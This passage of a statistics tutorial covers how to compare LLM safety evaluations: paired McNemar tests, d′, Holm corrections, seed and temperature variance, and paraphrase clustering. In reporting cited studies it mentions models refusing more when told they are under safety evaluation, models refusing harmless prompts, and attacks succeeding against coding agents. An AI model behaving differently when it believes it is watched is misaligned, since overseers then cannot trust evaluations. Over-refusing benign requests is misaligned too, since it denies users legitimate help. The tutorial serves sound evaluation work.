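Some researchers use a one-sided test, which checks for a change in only one specified direction. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) uses one to test whether adding a claim of legal authority to a prompt increases refusals. For a 10-to-4 split, the exact p-value is 0.09 with a one-sided test and 0.18 with a two-sided test. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the results, but a test for an increase in refusals cannot detect a decrease.

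### How much pairing saves

Paired analysis also narrows the confidence interval for a difference. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and to calculate the standard error from those differences. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores, then:

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

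Evan Miller called the reduction in variance from pairing "free" because it requires no extra questions. He says the variance falls by one third when two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives a reduction of one half.

In the example of 92 and 86, the correlation is only 0.31, and pairing lowers the standard error of the six-point lead from 0.044 to 0.037. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.01 to 0.13. Pairing lowers the standard error much more when two models are closely related. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared models with compressed versions of themselves, which store numbers less precisely to save memory. If both versions are right about half the time and disagree on a tenth of the questions, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

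One such compression lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 points across 25,282 questions. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, and a one-sided exact test gave a p-value of 0.00002. Treating the two accuracies as independent would have given a standard error of 0.44 points, too large to establish a drop this small with much confidence.

Agreements carry no information about the difference, so Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions on which models are unlikely to disagree. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which its result never changed. Removing those questions left 2,116 of the 2,472 disagreements between that model and a compressed version. Trimming a contrast set the same way would reduce the compute needed to compare models, but it would also change H and F, so d′ from the trimmed set would not be comparable with d′ from the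 full set.

### Testing misses and false alarms separately

So far, "right" has meant either flagging a harmful prompt or leaving a benign one alone. Combining the two can hide a large difference between models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* reports balanced accuracies of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini on a test of when to use a tool. Gemma seldom uses the tool even when it should, while Phi uses it on most examples, including many where it should not.

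Suppose model A flags more readily than model B on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts:

| | Only A flags | Only B flags | Mid-p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful prompts | 10 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Benign prompts | 10 | 2 | 0.02 |

A alone is right on 12 prompts (10 harmful ones that only A flags and 2 benign ones that only B flags), and B alone is right on another 12. A single test on all 200 prompts therefore gives a p-value of 1, even though the models behave differently. Separate tests on the harmful and benign prompts show that A catches more wrongdoing but also raises more false alarms. According to *Compbdt*, which describes a program for comparing two diagnostic tests, medical researchers have likewise traditionally compared sensitivity and specificity separately.

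Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used separate tests to study whether models refuse more when told in a note that they are in a safety evaluation. They ran four models in six languages on 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts, with and without the note. With the note, refusals of harmful prompts rose in all 24 combinations of model and language, by 13.8 points on average, and the rise was significant in 23 of them by McNemar's test. Refusals of benign prompts rose by 3.9 points.

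The larger rise for harmful prompts does not by itself mean better discernment, because lowering the threshold can raise H by more points than F. For the five Indian languages, Garg and colleagues report that benign refusals rose from 6.9% to 11.3%. Under the equal-variance theory, a threshold change that produced this increase would raise H by at most 11 points, but H rose by 14.4. This suggests a small gain in discernment, though the averages pool several models and languages.

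A test on harmful prompts alone can also give a very small p-value whose meaning is unclear. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small models 100 harmful requests in both English and Somali. Aya-23-8B refused 82 of them only in English and 4 only in Somali, a gap of 78 points with a McNemar p-value below 10⁻¹⁸. But 91 of its Somali answers were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, and only 4 complied with the request. The model also refused 34% of a separate set of 50 harmless Somali prompts, compared with 5% of the harmful ones, a difference that McNemar's test could not detect because it included only harmful prompts.

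*Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* offers a measure that compares discernment directly, which even two separate tests do not do. It uses only the discordant counts. For harmful prompts, the number that only A flags is divided by the number that only B flags, and the result is divided by the same ratio for benign prompts. If A differs from B only in caution, the two ratios should be about equal, at least when evidence follows logistic curves of equal spread. In the example above, both ratios are 10/2 = 5, so the measure equals 1.

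The variance of the measure's logarithm is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, here 1/10 + 1/2 + 1/10 + 1/2 = 1.2. The 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 8.6. So this test is large enough to detect the difference in caution, but either model could still have much better discernment. The measure requires all four counts to be above zero.

### McNemar's test on twins

The same test can be used within a single model by pairing its response to each harmful prompt with its response to the benign twin. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) discusses this kind of design in psychology, where people classify paired items one at a time.

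Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, gave Minerva-7B, an Italian model, 124 pairs of risky prompts and nearly identical harmless ones:

| | Refuses the harmless twin | Answers the harmless twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses the risky twin | 43 | 22 |
| Answers the risky twin | 0 | 59 |

The hit rate H is 65/124 = 0.52 and the false-alarm rate F is 43/124 = 0.35. The 43 pairs in which the model refuses both twins add equally to H and F, so they cancel in H − F. H − F therefore always equals the difference between the two discordant shares, here 22/124 − 0/124 = 0.18.

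In all 22 discordant pairs, the model refused the harmful twin and answered the harmless one, giving an exact p-value of about 0.0000005. But it treated the twins alike in the other 102 of 124 pairs, and its d′ is 0.45, far below that of any model in the XSTest table. In 23 of the double refusals, the model declined the harmless twin because it lacked information, and leaving those pairs out raises d′ to 0.64. A significant result on twins shows that a model can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts to some degree. This is weak support for a safety claim, because with enough pairs almost any model that responds to the content of the prompt will produce a significant result.

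### The covariance between twins

The standard error for d′ given earlier ignores the covariance between twins. The corrected formula subtracts a term for it:

variance of d′ ≈ variance of z(H) + variance of z(F) − 2(P_both − H × F) / (N × φ(z(H)) × φ(z(F)))

Here N is the number of pairs and P_both is the share of pairs in which the model flags both twins. If the model's responses to the twins were independent, P_both would equal H × F and the last term would be zero.

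For the model with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, P_both cannot exceed 0.10, because the model flags only 10% of the benign twins. The last term is therefore at most 2 × 0.01/(N × 0.0308) = 0.65/N, so the variance falls from 5.84/N to no less than 5.19/N. The standard error shrinks by at most 6%, which with 25 pairs is a drop from 0.48 to 0.46. It would instead grow by 41% if every false alarm came from a pair whose harmful twin the model missed.

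For Minerva the covariance is large because the model usually responds the same way to both prompts in a pair. P_both is 0.35, compared with 0.18 if the responses were independent. Accounting for the covariance reduces the standard error of d′ from 0.16 to 0.09 and narrows the interval from 0.14–0.77 to 0.28–0.63. The correction is smaller for a model with good discernment, which seldom responds the same way to both prompts.

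For the models that evaluators most want to measure, then, writing a benign twin for each harmful prompt hardly improves precision. Its main benefit is control over topic and style. Running two models on the same prompts, however, can make their comparison much more precise, as it did for the compressed models.

### Comparing two values of d′

McNemar's test compares rates, so a comparison of d′ needs another method. The bootstrap over whole pairs works here too, provided each draw includes both models' responses to both twins. The evaluator calculates the difference between the models' d′ values in each round, and the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Drawing separate samples for models A and B would usually make the interval too wide. *Compared to What?* (2026), on measuring the effects of prompt changes, likewise specifies that a case drawn twice for one condition must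 count twice in the other.

For two models with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10 on 100 pairs, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.24. The saving from pairing depends on how strongly their estimates are correlated:

| Correlation between the two d′ estimates | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

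The unit of resampling should be the largest group of linked prompts, which is sometimes bigger than a pair. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models' research proposals in 1,200 pairs, which came in 200 groups of six pairs with shared material. For the four models with published figures, resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling pairs. In the part of XSTest where two safe prompts share an unsafe one, all three prompts should be resampled together.

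Resampling can also create perfect scores. If a model misses one of 25 harmful prompts, 36% of the resamples will leave that prompt out and have a hit rate of 1. The evaluator should therefore apply the same correction, such as the log-linear rule, to both models in every resample. With so many corrected values, the interval depends heavily on the rule and is not very reliable.

GPT-4 and Llama 2 with its original system prompt had overlapping intervals for d′ on XSTest, but a paired comparison shows a clear difference on the safe prompts. GPT-4 missed 5 of the 200 unsafe prompts and Llama 2 missed 1, so the discordant split is either 4 to 0 or 5 to 1. Neither is significant by the exact or mid-p test. On the 250 safe prompts, GPT-4 gave 16 full refusals and Llama 2 gave 95. Even if no safe prompt was refused by both models, the split is 95 to 16, which is very strong evidence that GPT-4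 raises fewer false alarms.

The evidence on discernment is weaker. GPT-4's lead in d′ is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.42 if the estimates are independent. If the two models' errors overlapped as much as the totals allow, the standard error would fall to 0.33 and the p-value would be about 0.07. The formula is unreliable here because Llama 2 had only one miss. Still, a test on 450 prompts does not clearly establish which model has better discernment.

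### Many comparisons

A study that runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level has a 64% chance of at least one significant result when no real differences exist. Holm's method keeps that chance at 5% or less. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less than that, and so on. If an adjusted p-value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

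Davide and Collovà applied McNemar's test to a score from Minerva's internal activations in 12 risk categories. Four categories had p-values below 0.05. The smallest three were 0.0020, 0.0029 and 0.0177. Holm's correction multiplies these by 12, 11 and 10, giving 0.024, 0.032 and 0.177, so only two categories remain significant.

Chandrahas used the method to reanalyse a published ranking of nine models by their accuracy on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 questions. He corrected for all 36 possible comparisons between the models, not just the eight between neighbours in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Their uncorrected p-values were roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so each gap would have looked significant on its own.

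The published table contained only totals, so Chandrahas had to treat the models' scores as independent. Three is therefore probably an overestimate of how many gaps lose significance after the correction. If the models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, the uncorrected p-values would be about 0.002 or less, and all three gaps would remain significant after the correction.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. Garg and colleagues applied Holm's method to 24 tests on harmful prompts and separately to 24 on benign ones. This limits the chance of at least one false positive to 5% for each kind of prompt, but the chance across all 48 tests could be close to 10%.

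Running fewer tests avoids some of the loss. Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions and tests whether they differ at all. Davide and Collovà used it on 25 facts, each with a related falsehood that they worded in five ways. Minerva accepted the falsehood for 18 facts when the question presupposed it, as in asking for the population of "London, capital of France", and for one to four facts with each of the other wordings. Cochran's Q gave a p-value of about 0.00000001. Between the presupposition and false-premise wordings, the facts with different results split 16 to 1 (p = 0.0003), so 25 items can be enough to detect a difference that large.

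Kübler and colleagues combine results from several benchmarks by adding up the discordant counts and running one McNemar test on the totals. In their simulations, this worked best when a model had become worse on every benchmark. When it had become worse on only one, a better method was to test whether the largest drop across all the benchmarks was larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. An evaluator could apply both methods to the categories of a contrast set, testing harmful and benign prompts separately.

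Correcting for multiple comparisons makes significance especially hard to reach in small tests, because the number of discordant items limits how small an exact p-value can be. Ranking nine models takes 36 pairwise comparisons, and the smallest p-value must be below 0.0014 to remain significant under Holm's method. The exact test needs at least 11 discordant items to produce a p-value that small, even if all of them favour the same model.

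## Variation across temperatures, seeds and repeated runs

McNemar's test treats each response as fixed, but a model may flag a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. If an evaluator compared two models again on the same prompts, some discordant items would disappear and new ones would appear.

Most of this variation comes from sampling. The software draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. At temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry" (probability 0.8) or "Sure" (0.2). The software draws "Sorry" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, 94% at 0.5 and 67% at 2. At 0, it always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so a new seed gives a new set of draws from the same probabilities.

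### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

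The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two tokens are almost tied for most probable, a tiny error can swap them, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups in a common 16-bit number format, and zero in a 32-bit format. The competition has only 30 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the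 same model's standard deviation in the 16-bit format was 1 point.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines considers this explanation incomplete, because repeating the same multiplication on a chip gives exactly the same result every time. The order changes mainly because the batch size varies with the number of other requests the server is handling, which an evaluator using a company's public interface cannot control. When Thinking Machines substituted code that adds in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

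A change in a response's wording seldom changes its safety label. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) varied the batch conditions for three small models at temperature 0, and automatic scoring found changes in 0.51% of safety labels. Manual review of 63 candidate changes confirmed only 17, which implies a true rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Reruns can still matter in a close comparison. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that rerunning a condition with 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts moved H − F by 0.01 to 0.06.

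### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. It sampled 20 responses to each prompt from each model, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, or 70,080 in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose responses received more than one label.

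| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All 20 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

These flip rates count one odd label in 20 the same as an even split, so they don't measure the chance that a rerun changes a label. More runs can only raise them. The rates also depend on the number of label categories. With three categories, the average over the four models is 24.9%. With two, it is 17.8% if only full refusals count as flags and 11.4% if partial compliance counts too.

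Evaluators who run each prompt once will care more about how often a single response's label matches the majority label across seeds. Larsen calculated this for Llama 3.1 8B, using a different grader (Llama 3.1 70B), by comparing samples of one or three seeds with the majority label from all five.

| Temperature | Agreement with one seed | Agreement with three seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
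| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

A single response matched the majority of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. All these figures are slightly too high because the majority includes the responses being tested. However, a 10% error rate on individual prompts does not shift the hit rate by 10 points, because a prompt the model happened to refuse can offset one it happened to answer.

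Some of the flips come from the grader. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, yet Claude gave mixed labels for 9 of them. At least 9 of this model's 81 flips at that temperature are therefore grading errors. If Claude wavered equally often on the other prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81. For Llama, the same check found only 1 case in 643. Larsen also recalculated the flip rate for these two models using only responses on which both graders agreed, and it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That drop is not a measure of grader error, because the excluded responses probably include many that really were borderline. (Graders get a fuller treatment in the next section.)

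Unstable labels were concentrated in certain topics. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright, 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Contrast sets consist largely of cases near the boundary between harmful and benign, so their results may be less stable than those for the direct harmful requests in this study.

The study had no benign twins, so it could not measure false-alarm rates or the effect of temperature and seeds on d′. Suppose a higher temperature lowers a model's hit rate from 0.90 to 0.85. If the false-alarm rate stays at 0.10, d′ falls from 2.56 to 2.32, but if the false-alarm rate drops to 0.063, d′ is unchanged and the model has only become less cautious.

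### Larger models and benign prompts

Newer work covers larger models but does not fill this gap. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, 1,350 of which should be answered. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each of those prompts at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the refusals persisted. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts received at least one coherent non-refusal.

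The largest model kept only 84% of its refusals on one of the three datasets, the lowest figure in the study. This measure combines refusals of harmful prompts with mistaken refusals of benign ones. Losing refusals of harmful prompts lowers H, and losing mistaken refusals lowers F, so the combined figure does not show how d′ changed.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests whether attacks can compromise coding agents, reports four runs of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 824 combinations of a task and the software that runs the agent. The outcome was the same in all four runs for 692 combinations (84%). Attacks succeeded in 52.0% of individual runs. They succeeded at least once in four runs for 59.6% of combinations, which estimates the success rate for an attacker who can try four times.

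### Item noise and run-to-run noise

An evaluator with repeated runs can separate the variation between prompts from the variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this identity:

total variance = item variance + run variance

For yes-or-no flags, let pᵢ be the share of runs in which the model flags prompt i. The item variance is the variance of pᵢ across prompts. The run variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) across prompts. This term is zero for a prompt the model always or never flags and highest for one it flags half the time. For harmful prompts, the two variances add up to H(1 − H), where H is the mean of pᵢ over those prompts.

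Suppose model A always flags 80% of harmful prompts and flags the other 20% in half of its runs. Model B always flags 90% and never flags the other 10%. Both have a hit rate of 0.90 and a total variance of 0.09. For A, this is 0.04 item variance and 0.05 run variance, while for B it is all item variance. One run per prompt cannot distinguish the two models, even though retrying a refused request sometimes works with A and never works with B.

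Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of a score from N prompts with R runs each:

variance of score = (item variance + run variance / R) / N

More runs shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. Unlimited runs would show exactly how often model A flags each of these N prompts, but another N prompts would still give a different hit rate. The table applies the formula to model A, assuming that its responses to benign prompts vary in the same way around a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

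| Test | Standard error of H | Standard error of d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 pairs, 1 run | 0.060 | 0.48 |
| 25 pairs, 5 runs | 0.045 | 0.36 |
| 25 pairs, unlimited runs | 0.040 | 0.32 |
| 100 pairs, 1 run | 0.030 | 0.24 |

For model B, every row with 25 pairs would have a standard error of 0.060 for H, because repeating its runs adds no information.

The formula also shows that the spread across seeds reflects only part of the uncertainty. If an evaluator runs model A on 25 harmful prompts with five seeds, the five hit rates will have a standard deviation of about 0.045. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.02 for their average, so the reported margin of error would be about 0.04, but the correct margin for a claim about similar prompts is 0.09. For model B, every seed would give the same hit rate, so the error bar would be zero.

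Treating the 125 responses as independent prompts is another mistake. It gives a standard error of 0.027, but the correct value is 0.045 for a claim about new prompts and 0.02 for a claim about these 25 prompts. Zhou and colleagues found the same errors in real data from 99 programming problems with five runs each. The pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

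Lowering the temperature makes runs agree more, but it mostly moves variance from run-to-run noise to item noise, because prompts that the model flagged only sometimes become prompts that it flags always or never. On a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that run-to-run noise was larger than item noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Temperature 0 therefore makes a score easier to reproduce without making it a much better estimate for new prompts.

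### How much averaging helps

Wang seems to disagree with Zhou and colleagues about the value of repeated runs. In the programming study, which covered 16 models at a temperature of 0.3, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. About 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs, so there was little variation to average out.

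Wang reports much larger gains because his figures are for differences between two models on the same questions. Pairing removes much of the item noise but leaves the run-to-run noise in place. Averaging over runs then removes most of what is left. His example is a test of 164 programming questions on which a model scores about 50%:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
| --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
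| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 points |

In another example, the difference between two versions of a model trained from the same starting point had a z of 1.7, which is not significant. Averaging each version's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised z to 3.5. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so gains of this size may not carry over to refusals.

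Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two similar models than for estimating one model's hit rate. In a paired comparison with repeated runs, a model's score on each prompt is its share of correct responses over all runs.

The benefit of repeated runs also varies widely between tests. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 used a simulator to answer 200 science questions and switched between right and wrong answers on 59% of them over four runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol on *V³AST-Bench*, the published counts imply that run-to-run noise makes up about 17% of the variance of a single run. Larsen's figures for Llama 3.1 8B give a rough upper limit for refusals. At temperature 0, an average of 1.5% of labels differed from the majority for their prompt, so run-to-run noise was at most about 9% of the variance in the refusal rate. At temperature 1, an average of 7.4% of labels differed, which raises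 the limit to about 45%. Unlimited runs would therefore narrow the interval for Llama's hit rate by at most 5% at temperature 0 and 26% at temperature 1.

Scores that stabilize over repeated runs can look more accurate than they are. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares safety scores from one to nine runs with the score from all ten. For its safe models, the average gap fell from 8.3 points on a 100-point scale with one run to 0.9 with nine. The gap shrinks partly because the nine runs are among the ten. All the runs also use the same prompts, so the remaining 0.9-point gap doesn't include item noise, the variation that comes from the choice of prompts.

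### What repetition does to d′

Different ways of combining repeated runs can estimate different d′ values. The simplest way is to count flags over all runs and calculate H and F from the totals. This estimates the discernment of a single response, which is what a user normally gets.

Taking the majority response over repeated runs can raise d′ without any change in the model, because voting averages away much of the randomness in its responses. Suppose a model flags each harmful prompt in 70% of runs and each benign prompt in 30%, giving a d′ of 1.05. If the evaluator runs each prompt five times and records the majority response, H rises to 0.84, F falls to 0.16 and d′ becomes 1.96. Wang makes the same point about accuracy, noting that with enough votes, a model that is right 60% of the time on every question would approach 100%. A d′ from majority votes is therefore appropriate only if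 the deployed system also votes, and it is not comparable with one from single responses.

A prompt flagged in half of runs contributes half a flag to H, so ten such prompts affect H as much as five that the model always flags and five that it never flags. The difference matters for twins because a model that flags each twin half the time, independently, has a 25% chance of flagging only the harmful one in a single run. That looks like discernment, although the model does not distinguish the twins. Reporting how many prompts the model always, sometimes and never flags helps readers spot such cases.

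Pooling responses from conditions with different H and F causes a different error. Two of the operating points from the first section, H = 0.96 with F = 0.22 and H = 0.78 with F = 0.04, both have a d′ of 2.56. Pooling equal numbers of responses from these two conditions gives H = 0.87 and F = 0.13, for a d′ of only about 2.3. If the thresholds were a full standard deviation either side of the centre, instead of half a standard deviation, the pooled d′ would be 1.7. The ROC curve is concave, so a point halfway between two points on it lies below the curve, and the pooled d′ understates the model's discernment in both conditions.

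Temperature can change H and F. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports that the rate of safety failures in repeated tests rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Cacioli's results showed that evaluators should not assume temperature moves only the criterion, so they should calculate d′ separately at each temperature. If they have time to test only one, they should test the temperature the deployed system uses.

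By contrast, all seeds at one temperature share the same true H and F, so it is better to pool their flags and calculate d′ once. Averaging separate d′ values applies the correction for perfect scores to every seed. Suppose a model flags 24, 25, 25, 23 and 25 of 25 harmful prompts with five seeds. Under the log-linear rule, the five values of z(H) average 1.82, while the pooled count of 122 out of 125 gives 1.91.

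Pooling runs also raises the maximum d′. A flawless model scores 4.14 on one run of 25 pairs and 5.31 on five pooled runs of the same 25 pairs. Comparisons of d′ near the maximum therefore require the same number of prompts and the same number of runs. To compute a confidence interval, the evaluator can resample whole pairs, keeping all runs of each pair together.

Even two or three runs per prompt let an evaluator estimate the item and run variances. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of that size, followed by spending whatever is left mainly on new problems. (How to divide a fixed budget comes up again under sample size.)

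## Variation across paraphrases and graders

Besides running each prompt several times, evaluators often word it in several ways. Six wordings of 50 pairs make 300 harmful prompts and 300 benign ones, but a model that refuses a request in one wording will usually refuse it in the other five. The six responses therefore form a cluster and carry much less information than responses to six unrelated requests.

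### The design effect

The design effect, already used to correct an AUC for paraphrases, depends on the number of wordings per prompt (m) and the correlation between a model's responses to two wordings of the same prompt (ρ, or rho).

The variance of a sum of m responses consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times as large as a variance. A sum of independent responses has only the variances. The clustered sum therefore has a larger variance, by this factor:

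design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With six wordings and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4, so the 300 versions give about as much statistical precision as 300/4 = 75 independent pairs.

| Wordings of each of 50 pairs | Versions | Effective number of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 63 |
| 3 | 150 | 68 |
| 6 | 300 | 75 |
| 12 | 600 | 79 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 83 |

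The last row is 50/ρ. Adding 34 new pairs, each in one wording, would provide more information than any number of paraphrases of the original 50.

For a model with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, the standard error of d′ is 0.14 with 300 independent pairs and 0.28 with 75. The Wilson interval for the hit rate runs from 0.86 to 0.93 with 300 pairs and from 0.81 to 0.95 with 75. The same formula applies to repeated runs of one prompt, where ρ is the item variance as a share of total variance.

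An evaluator doesn't have to estimate ρ to get this right. If every prompt has the same number of wordings, they can calculate the share of wordings flagged for each harmful twin, take the standard deviation of the 50 shares and divide it by √50. In the example the shares have a standard deviation of 0.245, which gives a standard error of 0.035 for H. Treating the 300 responses as independent gives 0.017. When some prompts have more wordings than others, the general formula is:

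clustered SE = √(sum over pairs of (sum of deviations within the pair)²) / number of responses

A deviation is a response (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise) minus the overall rate. The formula sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so deviations in the same direction add up and the standard error reflects their correlation. With only a couple of dozen pairs, this standard error tends to be somewhat too small. For d′, bootstrapping over whole pairs also accounts for the correlation.

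### Three hundred requests, nine hundred prompts

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* provides a real example of clustered prompts. Gondil assembled 300 base requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and added two paraphrases of each to make 900 prompts. Four models first predicted whether they would refuse each prompt, then responded to it in a fresh conversation.

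GPT-5.2 refused some wordings and answered others for 75 of the 300 requests, compared with 32 to 38 for the two Claude models. Gondil's error counts imply that GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of all prompts. Together, that refusal rate and the 75 split requests give a ρ of about 0.65 for its refusals. The design effect is then 2.3, so the 900 prompts measure its refusal rate about as precisely as 390 unrelated requests would.

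The published intervals are for a different score, the accuracy of the models' predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time (94.4 to 96.9) and Sonnet 4 93.0% (91.3 to 94.7). These intervals match those for 900 independent responses, so Gondil seems to have ignored the clusters. If the responses are treated as independent, Sonnet 4.5's lead of 2.7 points has a z of 2.5, which supports the paper's reading that introspection improved between generations. The lead is not significant if ρ for correct predictions exceeds about 0.3.

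That ρ is probably lower than the one for refusals. When a model refuses only some wordings of a request, a prediction that stays the same across wordings is right for some and wrong for others, which lowers the correlation. A correlation measured on one score therefore can't be used for another, even in the same dataset.

### When a paraphrase changes the request

The design effect assumes that all versions of a prompt are the same request in different words. This is harder to guarantee for harmful requests than for exam questions, because a small change of wording can make a request more or less harmful. For example, if a careless paraphrase of the harmful prompt in the IntegrityBench pair from the first section mentioned a record of contamination, the prompt would become close to the benign one. A model that complied would then be scored as a miss, even though complying was the right response.

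In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), swapping one alarming word for a harmless synonym in benign prompts that a model had refused lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points across eight models. Replacing an inert word changed refusals by at most 2 points. Deleting a whole phrase, such as "without getting caught", from another 57 prompts lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points. The paper notes that this deletion changes the request. Asking how to do something without getting caught gives the model real evidence about the person's intentions.

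The synonym result is a fault in the models, and evaluators should count it as false alarms. The deletion result may reflect good judgement. Evaluators can separate the two by asking people who haven't seen any responses to rate how harmful each wording is, then dropping or relabelling the wordings whose rating has changed. Dropping wordings because the model's response changed would hide the fault the test is meant to detect.

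Even closely matched paraphrases can change one model's refusal rate much more than another's. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested two versions of a sentence claiming that the user is a lawyer, matched in length and style. Llama refused 11 of 200 requests with one version and 12 with the other, while Apertus refused 34 and 57. If an evaluator had used only one version, the reported refusal rate for Apertus would have depended considerably on which one they chose, and the confidence interval would not have reflected that variation.

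### Messing's total evaluation error

Someone also has to decide whether each response is a refusal, and in large evaluations that is usually another language model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, combines the uncertainty from items, wordings, temperatures, graders and repeated runs under the name total evaluation error. The underlying model is a sum:

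score = overall mean + item + wording + temperature + grader + two-way interactions + residual

An interaction is an effect specific to a combination. For instance, one grader may be unusually strict about one particular response without being strict in general. With N items, V wordings, M graders and R repeats, and leaving out temperature, the variance of the mean score is roughly:

item/N + wording/V + grader/M + item×wording/(N·V) + item×grader/(N·M) + wording×grader/(V·M) + residual/(N·V·M·R)

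Each name stands for the variance of that effect. Only the terms with N in the denominator shrink when the evaluator adds prompts.

In the safety example, the items were 141 responses by four models to hazardous prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Three other models graded each response as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures. Grader choice accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean score, the grader-by-item interaction for 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5%. Naive standard errors, which reflect only variation between items, were 53% to 70% smaller than the correct ones.

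An April 2026 version of the paper instead decomposes the variance of single verdicts, and the grader-by-item interaction is the largest component, at 43.9%. The two rankings are compatible because averaging over 141 items largely cancels disagreements about particular items but does not reduce the effect of one grader's general leniency.

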